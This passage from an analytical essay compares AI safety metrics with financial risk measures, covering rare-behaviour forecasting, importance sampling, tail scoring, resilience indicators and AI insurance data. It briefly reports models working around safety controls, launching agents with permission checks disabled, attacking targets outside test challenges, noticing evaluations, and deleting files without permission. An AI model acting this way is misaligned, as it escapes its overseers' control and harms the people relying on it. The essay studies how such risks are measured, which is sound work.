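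Anthropic's figure comes from monitoring its staff's real use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety controls, and in very rare cases it launched other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses (completions). The figure doesn't depend on tests matching real use, at least for Anthropic's staff, but it excludes failures the monitors missed. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.063%, because one coding task may involve many completions.

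### What a small rate means at scale

If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the expected number of harmful responses in n is n × p. A failure that occurs once in a million responses therefore occurs about 1,000 times in a billion. People now send language models billions of queries a day, so a billion responses is less than a day's use.

| Chance of failure per response | Chance that 1,000 tests show no failure | Expected failures in a billion responses |
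| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 1 |

A developer who runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures can't tell the last three rows apart. A common rule of thumb is that if n independent tests produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The monitor gave none of Astra's 54,218 tasks a grade of 4, the grade for behavior that is part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's intentions. By this rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 18,000, or 55,000 cases in a billion tasks like these.

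If a million responses each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. In practice, failures may not be independent, because one user may discover a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards and share it with many others, who can then produce the same failure.

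### Forecasting from the highest probabilities in a test

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request nearly every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a given behavior. The researchers wanted to test a few hundred queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own models.

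Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Just as the averages of large samples tend towards a normal distribution, their maximums, after rescaling, tend towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. One type arises from heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, another from quantities with an upper limit, and the third, the Gumbel, mostly from thinner-tailed distributions such as the normal.

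Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel type. A probability can't exceed 1, so they first converted each elicitation probability p into a score with no upper limit:

s = −log(−log p)

If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line. Writing s(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds:

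log(1/n) = a × s(n) + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues estimated a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended the line to a larger n. In terms of the original probabilities, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the first two rows of this table come from a test and that the factor is one half:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability expected | −log₁₀ p |
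| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 | 1 |

No query in the test has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behavior, but the forecast is that one of 100,000 queries will have a 1 in 10 chance of producing it.

The choice of the Gumbel is partly an educated guess. Jones and colleagues reasoned that searching through more queries for the most dangerous one is like training a model for longer, and that the logarithm of a model's error falls linearly with the logarithm of training. This analogy doesn't prove that the Gumbel is the right choice, so support for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

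To check them, the researchers generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results for up to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific dangerous answer, which takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of responses. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each sample.

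| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, normal distribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 240 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 330 |

The normal distribution failed here for much the same reason as in finance. Most scores in a sample are ordinary, and they determine the shape of the fitted curve, including its tail. When the number of test queries rose from 100 to 1,000, the normal distribution's error in forecasting the share of queries above a threshold grew from a factor of about 2,000 to 11,000. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the other method.

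An average error of a factor of 50 is still large, and the errors were uneven. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For the average to reach 50, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method did better when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, with 86% of the misuse forecasts within a factor of ten.

In a smaller, more realistic check, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful dangerous information anywhere in them. The average error was a factor of only 1.5, or 17 percentage points.

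Fitting a line to ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. If the second measurement in the example had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have dropped from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six. They thought the method would extend to such scales, but checking this by simulating a billion queries would have taken too much computation. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails.

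### Estimating rare outputs with fewer samples

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test query, and measuring a small probability by repeating the query takes thousands of responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, looked for a way to measure small probabilities with fewer responses.

The usual test, which takes one response per request, can miss both harmful answers in the tail and differences between models. In a first experiment, researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that anyone can download, without trying to trick the models into complying. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same failure rate, 1.6%. After 10,000 responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

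Those high percentages depend on the AI model that judged the responses. If a judge wrongly labels one in 10,000 harmless responses as harmful, then with 10,000 responses per request, 63% of requests will have at least one false alarm. Errors too infrequent to matter in an ordinary test can therefore outnumber the real cases of a rare event. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, which would also affect their more efficient method.

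That method is importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. Instead of sampling from the model under test, the researchers sample from an altered version that misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. Let h(x) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a harmful response from the original model is:

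P(harm) = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is an average over responses from the altered model, with each harmful response weighted by p(x)/q(x). With k sampled responses, the estimate is:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and the altered model gives one in half of its responses. A sample of 500 responses from the original has a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers, while a sample of 500 from the altered model contains about 250. If every harmful answer is 5,000 times more likely from the altered model, each has a weight of 0.0002, and the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000.

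In practice, the weights vary. If the altered model rarely gives an answer that the original gives relatively often, that answer gets a huge weight, and a single occurrence can dominate the estimate, just as one loss can dominate an ES from historical simulation. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for an altered model whose harmful answers were as similar as possible to the original's. They could also blend in the original model, so that every answer it might give remained possible.

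Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. For example, 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because the benchmark came from a sample of 10,000 responses. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no harmful response, and the researchers excluded requests with a benchmark of zero. Some of their other estimates, down to about 5 in a trillion, were too small to check by repeated sampling.

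The estimated chance of a harmful answer depended heavily on the wording of the request. Another AI model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping roughly the same meaning. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated chance was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the rewrites. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

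To deal with this, Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst case among new queries. If F(t) is the share of test queries whose probability of harm is no higher than t, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds t is:

1 − F(t)ⁿ

For example, if one query in 1,000 is above the threshold, 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the researchers used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the other 70%, so the new set was little more than twice as large. The random split probably also put rewrites of the same request in both sets.

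Importance sampling requires access to a model's inner workings, which outside researchers don't have for the leading commercial models. A developer could use it on its own models, but Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions and on models that answer without reasoning first. They describe how to extend it to longer conversations and reasoning models but leave the experiments to future work.

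### Averaging the worst 5% of prompts

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied ES to AI models directly. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three AI judges score each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. They combined the four scores, each between 0 and 1, into one:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

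H is close to 1 for any very bad response, so it barely separates the worst responses from other very bad ones. Abhishek and colleagues therefore converted it to L = −log(1 − H), which keeps rising as H approaches 1. They ranked models mainly by their average L over the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 of the 901. The last column of the table shows the share of each model's total score that comes from those prompts.

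| Model | Mean score | Mean of the worst 5% | Share of total from the worst 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are the clearest case of similar means and different tails. Claude has a slightly lower mean, but its worst 5% is 8% higher. Abhishek and colleagues write in their summary that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but no such pair in their main results differs by close to that much. Ranking all 11 models by the mean instead of the worst 5% swaps only these two.

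One proposal is that a buyer exclude any model whose worst 5% exceeds a chosen limit. A limit of 4 would leave the same five models as a limit of 0.6 on the mean. For this set of models and prompts, the average was nearly as good a guide as the tail.

The last column gives a stronger reason to measure the tail. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of the total harm in the model with the lowest mean, but only about a fifth in the model with the highest mean. If this pattern holds more widely, the worst prompts will account for a larger share of the harm as models improve, even as the falling mean looks more reassuring.

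However, a formula without the logarithm would give different shares. A worst-5% average covers one prompt in 20, which is not very far into the tail. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. A model can also score well by refusing to answer, which may cause harm if someone needed the answer.

### Rare outputs and large harms

All three papers assess what a model produces, and none estimates the deaths, financial losses or damage to systems that might follow. Jones et al. and Angell et al. classify each output as harmful or not, and estimate the probability of a harmful one. SHARP grades severity, but the grade is a judge's opinion of the text.

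A model that fails less often can still cause more harm. Suppose one model gives 1,000 harmful responses in a billion, each costing someone $1,000. Another gives ten in a billion, of which nine cost $1,000 each and the tenth helps an attacker do $1bn of damage. The second model's failure rate is 100 times lower, but it causes about 1,000 times as much harm. The Basel backtest has the same limitation as a failure rate, because it counts exceedances without measuring their size.

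The same output can also have very different consequences. Dangerous instructions may go to a curious student or to someone with a laboratory, and an AI agent that ignores a restriction may have access to a test account or to a company's payment system. To estimate the loss, a developer would have to model the people and systems around the AI model, and developers have far less data on those than on the model's outputs.

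Anthropic assesses catastrophic harm mainly by argument. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment (behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions) is low. The assessed risk of catastrophe can rise even when average behavior improves. Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behavior overall than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's automated audit, but Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

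An argument of this kind can cover an event that has never happened, which a failure rate can't. But no one can backtest it, and the people who write it may overlook or dismiss a danger, as UBS did when it chose its stress scenarios.

### Are test prompts like data from calm markets?

Banks underestimated their risk before 2007 partly because their data came from quiet years. OpenAI, by contrast, builds many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. In this respect the tests resemble stressed VaR, which takes its data from the worst year on record.

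These tests have the same weakness as stressed VaR because both rely on problems that are already known. People now use models as agents that browse, spend money and run software, and old conversations contain few examples of what can go wrong in such work. Even a very hard test can therefore omit the situation that causes the most damage.

Small changes in a test can also produce very different rates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Neither figure is the rate in actual use, which depends on how carefully people write their instructions.

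Unlike a market from which a bank collects data, an AI model can recognize when it is being tested. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked such awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

### The case for failure rates

Even so, developers have good reasons to keep reporting average rates. One is that measuring them takes far fewer responses than measuring the tail. Sampling each of the 313 requests in Angell and colleagues' study once takes 313 responses per model. Sampling each request 10,000 times takes more than 3 million, and importance sampling with 1,000 responses per request still takes 313,000.

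Averages are also precise enough to show whether a new model is better than the last. On the same 54,218 coding tasks, Astra had 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. If the two models were equally likely to fail and the flags were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. Neither model had a flag at level 4, so the same test can't show which is safer at that level.

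If a new model makes the same kinds of mistakes half as often, it should do half as much harm, whatever the shape of the tail. SHARP's nearly identical rankings suggest that models with fewer ordinary failures often do better on their worst prompts too. But harm falls in proportion to the number of mistakes only if they stay the same kind, and a more capable model with more access can do more damage with each one.

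Comparisons over several years are harder. OpenAI cautions that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its tests and grading methods change. It dropped two older tests of whether models resist malicious instructions hidden in outside content, because recent models had nearly perfect scores.

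## Resilience indicators and the losses they leave out

A country can reduce the damage AI does without changing any AI model, for example by patching software faster or stockpiling medicines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as a society's ability to withstand shocks, absorb the damage, recover and adapt. It calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Resilience indicators are meant to measure how well a society copes. Those for AI are new, but governments have reported similar figures on disasters for years.

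### Disaster deaths, excluding COVID-19

In 2015, UN members adopted the Sendai Framework, an agreement to reduce disaster losses by 2030. It has seven targets, which the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) tracks with 38 indicators. The first target is to make the average death rate lower in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. Its main indicator, according to PreventionWeb's *Sendai Framework Indicators*, is the number of dead and missing people per 100,000 population. The table gives some April 2026 figures from UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*.

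| Indicator | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead and missing per 100,000, yearly average | 2.12 (2005–2014) | 0.75 (2016–2025) |
| People affected per 100,000, yearly average | 1,227 (2005–2014) | 2,449 (2016–2025) |
| Countries with a national disaster strategy | 56 (2015) | 151 (2026) |
| Countries with early warning systems for several hazards | 55 (2015) | 128 (2026) |

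The death rate fell by 65%, which *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, from the UN Statistics Division, attributes partly to early warning systems and other preparations. But the first two rows exclude COVID-19. WFUNA's *WIMUN NY26 GA2Uni Study Guide* (2025), written for a simulation of the UN, reproduces earlier UN figures in which 37 countries reported 836,757 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is more than twice the 379,000 disaster deaths counted over the whole of the latest decade, an average of 37,900 a year. Adding the COVID-19 deaths would raise the latest rate to about 2.4 per 100,000 and turn the 65% fall into a rise of about 14%.

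UNDRR clearly labels the exclusion, and there are good reasons for it. A government could learn very little about whether its flood warnings work from a rate that included the pandemic. But the 65% fall does not measure resilience to every kind of disaster.

Even without exclusions, a ten-year average can depend on a single event. The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed well over 200,000 people, according to PreventionWeb, and it struck days before the baseline period began. It would add at least 20,000 deaths a year to any ten-year average that included it, compared with a baseline average of 88,185. So part of the measured improvement could be due to chance.

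The baseline has also changed. In October 2024, UNDRR gave the 2005–2014 death rate as 1.61 per 100,000, but by April 2026 it gave 2.12 for the same years. With the old baseline, the fall to 0.75 would be 53%. More countries had started reporting in the meantime, which may explain the change.

The last two rows of the table count plans and systems, whether or not they work. Sixty-two countries rated their own early warning systems as limited to moderate in effectiveness.

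### Incidents, patches and recovery times

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of how well a country could cope with AI risks. It divides the indicators into vulnerability (the conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures that reduce the risk). For cyberattacks, coping indicators could include incident tracking, the share of systems with current security patches and the number of security professionals. For biological attacks, they could include emergency plans and stocks of medical supplies.

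Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia and found several gaps, such as weak stockpiling for health emergencies. But they had no standard for how much resilience would be enough. Many of their sources were international rankings, and a country can rank highly and still be unprepared if every other country is less prepared.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and applied it to Microsoft's public documents. In this version, a company adds to coping capacity if it gives customers tools to detect failures quickly and helps them respond. It also adds to vulnerability as its products spread, because more people depend on them.

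Businesses already use similar measures for ordinary computer failures. *Operational resilience metrics*, a guide from Commvault, which sells data recovery software, lists the time to detect a problem among the key figures to track, and its recovery plan includes measuring recovery times.

All of these figures are useful for routine management, but a good average can hide a disastrous case. Suppose a company has 100 failures, of which 99 take an hour to fix and one takes 30 days. The median recovery time is one hour and the mean is 8.2 hours. If the company halves the time for the 99 ordinary failures, the median also halves, but the mean falls only to 7.7 hours and the longest failure still takes 30 days to fix. Detection times also leave out failures that nobody detected. Patching rates count every computer equally, so a country could patch 99% of its computers within a week and still leave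 the ones that control its power grid exposed.

The World Economic Forum's *Why leaders must transform cyber resilience measurement* (2026) argues that organizations should measure resilience "where disruption can propagate". If a thousand companies each have a good recovery plan, but every plan relies on the same supplier, a company-by-company average won't show that they all depend on it.

### An invented example

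In an invented example, ordinary AI harm costs a society $1bn every year, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs a further $10,000bn. The society can afford one of two defences. The first halves ordinary harm, and the second halves the chance of the catastrophe.

| | No defence | Halve ordinary harm | Halve the chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical year's loss | $1bn | $0.5bn | $1bn |
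| 99% VaR | $1bn | $0.5bn | $1bn |
| Expected loss | $11bn | $10.5bn | $6bn |
| 99% ES | $1,001bn | $1,000.5bn | $501bn |

With no defence, the expected loss is $1bn plus 0.1% of $10,000bn, or $11bn. In the worst 1% of years, the loss is $10,001bn in a tenth of them and $1bn in the rest, an average of $1,001bn.

The first defence halves the typical year's loss and the 99% VaR, but it lowers the expected loss by only 4.5% and the 99% ES by 0.05%. The second lowers the expected loss by 45% and the 99% ES by half, but leaves the typical year's loss unchanged. A government that judged the defences by the typical year would choose the first and see no benefit in the second.

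Waiting for more data wouldn't help much. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99%, and in that case the ten-year average is $1bn both with no defence and with the second defence. ES calculated from those ten years would also be $1bn. To get the ES in the table, someone has to include the catastrophe in the calculation before it happens.

A defence against ordinary harm can increase the expected loss. The first defence would do so if it also raised the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to more than 0.105%. This might happen if everyone bought the same security product and it had a serious flaw.

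These results depend on a catastrophe that accounts for ten-elevenths of the expected loss. It is much harder to establish whether real AI losses are anything like this.

### What the incident data show

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to use data. The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and many of the other contributors work for insurers and brokers, so they have a commercial interest in persuading businesses and insurers that AI risk needs dedicated cover. Others came from universities, research groups and AI developers.

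Trout and colleagues built one index of AI incidents and another of AI use, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3. Incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%, even though the number of incidents had nearly quadrupled. Total harm went up unless the average incident became much less harmful.

The incident index combines press reports of incidents, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish on enforcing their rules. It counts both harms and actions that prevent harm, such as banning an account. The ratio still fell in almost every test in which Trout and colleagues dropped one or two series, but the size of the fall varied a great deal. When they compared OpenAI's content moderation with the number of ChatGPT messages, the ratio fell by only 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. They caution that three yearly data points can't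 establish a trend and that the ratio doesn't describe "the distribution of losses".

Trout and colleagues rely on individual cases to gauge the size of losses. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which a tribunal later made the airline honor. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues think each suit could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

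These cases are weak evidence of a heavier tail. The Air Canada case was famous, but it may not have been the most expensive of its year, and the later figures are allegations or guesses about settlements. The largest loss also tends to grow with the number of incidents, even if the distribution stays the same. For a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the typical largest loss among n incidents is proportional to n^(1/a). If the number of incidents grows by a factor of 3.8, the largest loss roughly doubles when the exponent is 2 and grows by a factor of 3.8 when it is 1.

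A better argument for a heavy tail is that many businesses depend on the same few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80% of AI deployments, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. They also say this might not happen, because each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers have a backup from another provider, and companies patch flaws quickly.

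### Two models of extreme losses

In place of data, Perrier proposed starting with losses from an older technology and adding a tail. To model an AI system that picks goods in a warehouse, for example, an analyst could use records from conventional robots for the ordinary cases and a heavy-tailed distribution for a small share, ε, of extreme failures:

P(loss ≤ t) = (1 − ε) × P(ordinary loss ≤ t) + ε × P(extreme loss ≤ t)

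In such a model, AI can lower the average error while increasing the chance of a disaster. Until there are enough data to estimate ε and the heaviness of the tail, the analyst has to choose them by judgment, and that choice can determine the result. For example, if the extreme losses have a tail exponent of 1 or below, ES is infinite however small ε is.

A second paper, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), tries to explain where a heavy tail might come from. It assumes that an AI system is safe while some quantity, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, stays below a critical level, and that above this level the system jumps to a different state and causes a loss. It concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

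This conclusion depends heavily on how the loss behaves near the threshold. Suppose the quantity exceeds the threshold by a distance d, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the loss is 1/d, it is very large just past the threshold, and the chance of a loss greater than y is 1/y, a Pareto tail with exponent 1. If the loss is d, it cannot exceed 1.

Perrier's theorem assumes that losses grow without limit close to the threshold. In the paper's main example, however, the loss starts small and grows with distance from the threshold. Losses then have a Pareto-like tail only if the underlying quantity reaches extreme values often enough, which it doesn't under a normal distribution. The paper describes how a heavy tail could arise, but it contains no data on AI losses and so gives no evidence that one exists.

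### What 272 experts believe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn in financial losses or comparable damage to something like democracy.

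The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That estimate fell to 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, and five risks stayed above 10%.

These percentages summarize beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. A few people can have a large effect on an average. If nine experts say 2% and the tenth says 82%, the mean is 10%. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. They were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and some had volunteered, so they may have been more worried than most. Saeri and colleagues found the experts' answers within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms,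 but that is loose agreement, since 1% and 10% are an order of magnitude apart.

Combining the 18 figures as if the risks were unrelated would also be wrong. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but only 10% if they would all happen together or not at all. The study didn't collect estimates of the combined chance.

The answers also give no measure of a catastrophe's size, since a loss of $101bn and a loss of $10,000bn fall into the same category. The study therefore supports the view that many specialists take extreme losses seriously, but it can't be used to calculate ES. It is not entirely independent of the insurance report, because Trout and at least five others co-wrote both.

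Taken together, the evidence makes a heavy tail plausible, mainly because so many businesses share suppliers. Nobody has measured it.

### Does the comparison with banks hold?

Banks in 2007 had several years of calm data, and the data on AI have a similar weakness. The incident index covers only three years. Many of the flaws that could have affected large numbers of AI systems at once were found by security researchers before anyone exploited them at scale, so the record contains few of the losses that matter most.

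Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it sat in general policies that neither priced nor excluded AI risk. Like the mortgage tranches that UBS's models left out, this exposure is real but missing from the usual figures. Nearly half of the underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing AI agents.

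A third similarity is that people judged by either kind of metric can have an incentive to improve the figure without reducing the largest risks. A trader could lower VaR by moving losses past the 99% cut-off. An official whose budget depends on average recovery time has a reason to fix many small failures first, even if one large weakness matters more. A company judged by its number of incidents has a reason not to disclose them, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information. These incentives are reasons to expect distorted figures, but they don't prove that anyone has distorted an AI resilience indicator.

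The comparison works less well for checking forecasts, because backtesting ES is difficult for a bank but practically impossible for society-wide losses from AI. A bank can compare its VaR with about 250 trading results a year. A country gets one total a year, and would wait 1,000 years on average to see a catastrophe that has a 0.1% chance of happening each year. AI also changes too fast for old data to stay relevant. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

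Another difference is that a bank can compare its ES with the capital it holds to absorb losses. In the invented example, the 99% ES of $1,001bn doesn't correspond to any reserve a government could realistically set aside for AI. Neither reserves nor insurance can undo deaths, and Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes up to about $50bn and almost none above that.

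Finally, other banks can take over a failed bank's customers, but nothing can replace a society that suffers an irreversible loss. This difference is partly one of degree, since so many banks were in trouble in 2008 that governments had to rescue them, but it affects which measure is useful. Suppose a second society has the same $1bn of ordinary harm and a 1% yearly chance of losing a further $1,000bn. Its expected loss is $11bn and its 99% ES is $1,001bn, the same as in the first example. If a society could recover from a $1,000bn loss but not from a $10,000bn one, the first situation would be much more dangerous, but ES doesn't reflect the difference.

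The banking history is therefore a good reason to distrust averages from quiet years, but a much weaker reason to adopt expected shortfall for society as a whole.

### When an average is informative

According to the UN Statistics Division, disasters killed an average of 41,023 people a year in 2015–2024, less than half the baseline figure. That average omits a pandemic, but a defender of ordinary indicators can reply that the ordinary harm it measures still matters in itself.

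Ordinary AI harm may also be larger than in the invented example. When Saeri and colleagues tested their questions, they raised the threshold for a financial catastrophe from $10bn because some AI risks already cost more than that each year. If ordinary harm were $10bn a year and everything else stayed the same, halving it would lower the expected loss by 25% instead of 4.5%.

The reply is even stronger if small and large losses have the same causes. The next table uses the original example, in which ordinary harm is $1bn, and shows what happens if the defence that halves this harm also changes the chance of catastrophe.

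| Side effect on the chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Change from $11bn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by half | $5.5bn | −50% |
| Falls by a tenth | $9.5bn | −14% |
| No change | $10.5bn | −4.5% |
| Rises by a tenth | $11.5bn | +4.5% |

The typical year's loss is an excellent guide to resilience if the chance of catastrophe falls in proportion to ordinary harm, so that halving one halves the other. But even a small side effect on catastrophic risk matters more than the whole reduction in ordinary harm.

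Anaesthesia is an encouraging case. Trout and colleagues describe how US insurers and anaesthetists pooled malpractice claims from accidents of all kinds and used the data to write safer procedures. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%, so the worst outcomes declined faster than the rest. Small and large accidents probably shared many causes, such as a breathing problem that staff noticed early in one case and late in another.

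The average AI loss is evidence about large losses only when the same fault can cause both small and large ones, with chance deciding how bad the result is. One example is an AI agent that sometimes deletes files without permission, because the files may be worthless or irreplaceable. If the developer makes such deletions half as common, the worst ones should become rarer too. But a drop in the number of refund policies a chatbot invents is no evidence about whether someone could use AI to make a biological weapon.

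The defence must also keep failures from becoming more closely linked. Suppose 1,000 companies each use their own AI system, and each system has an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 100 companies lose their system each year. If they all switch to one provider with a 1% annual chance of failing, the average drops to ten. But there is now a 1% chance each year that all 1,000 lose their system together, which was practically impossible before.

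Comparing an indicator with a measure of more severe harm can show whether it works as a proxy, as was done for anaesthesia using the share of severe claims. In the Sendai data, deaths from disasters fell by 65% while the number of people affected doubled, so neither figure could have been a proxy for the other.

### Reporting the tail

A loss-exceedance curve shows the yearly chance of a loss larger than each possible amount. Insurers use models of hurricanes and earthquakes to estimate these chances. The table gives four points on the curve for the invented example and adds a third defence that halves the size of the catastrophe.

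| Yearly chance of a loss above | No defence | Halve ordinary harm | Halve the chance of catastrophe | Halve the size of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0.75bn | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| $10bn | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| $1,000bn | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| $7,500bn | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0% |

The last two defences have the same expected loss and the same 99% ES, but the curve separates them. A government can also use it to look up the chance of a loss too large to recover from. Nothing is lost by publishing the whole curve, because the expected loss is the area under it:

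expected loss = ∫ P(L > x) dx, with x running from 0 to infinity

Trout and colleagues want risk modelers to estimate the AI losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. These are the 99% and 99.6% VaRs, and in the invented example both are $1bn. A curve that stopped there would leave out the catastrophe, so it has to continue to much rarer events.

The far end of the curve would rest on judgment, and a smooth line could make guesses look like measurements. To avoid this, a publisher could mark where the data stop and show the range of expert estimates beyond that point. For each risk, the Delphi study gives the chance of exceeding its catastrophe threshold. This is close to one point on such a curve, although it covers five years and combines several kinds of harm. Asking the same experts about losses above $1,000bn and $10,000bn would add more points.

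Estimates of rare events can be useful. Trout and colleagues report that insurers of early nuclear power plants expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 years. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was the right order of magnitude. The insurers had very little accident data, but they inspected plants closely and would have to pay if they were wrong.

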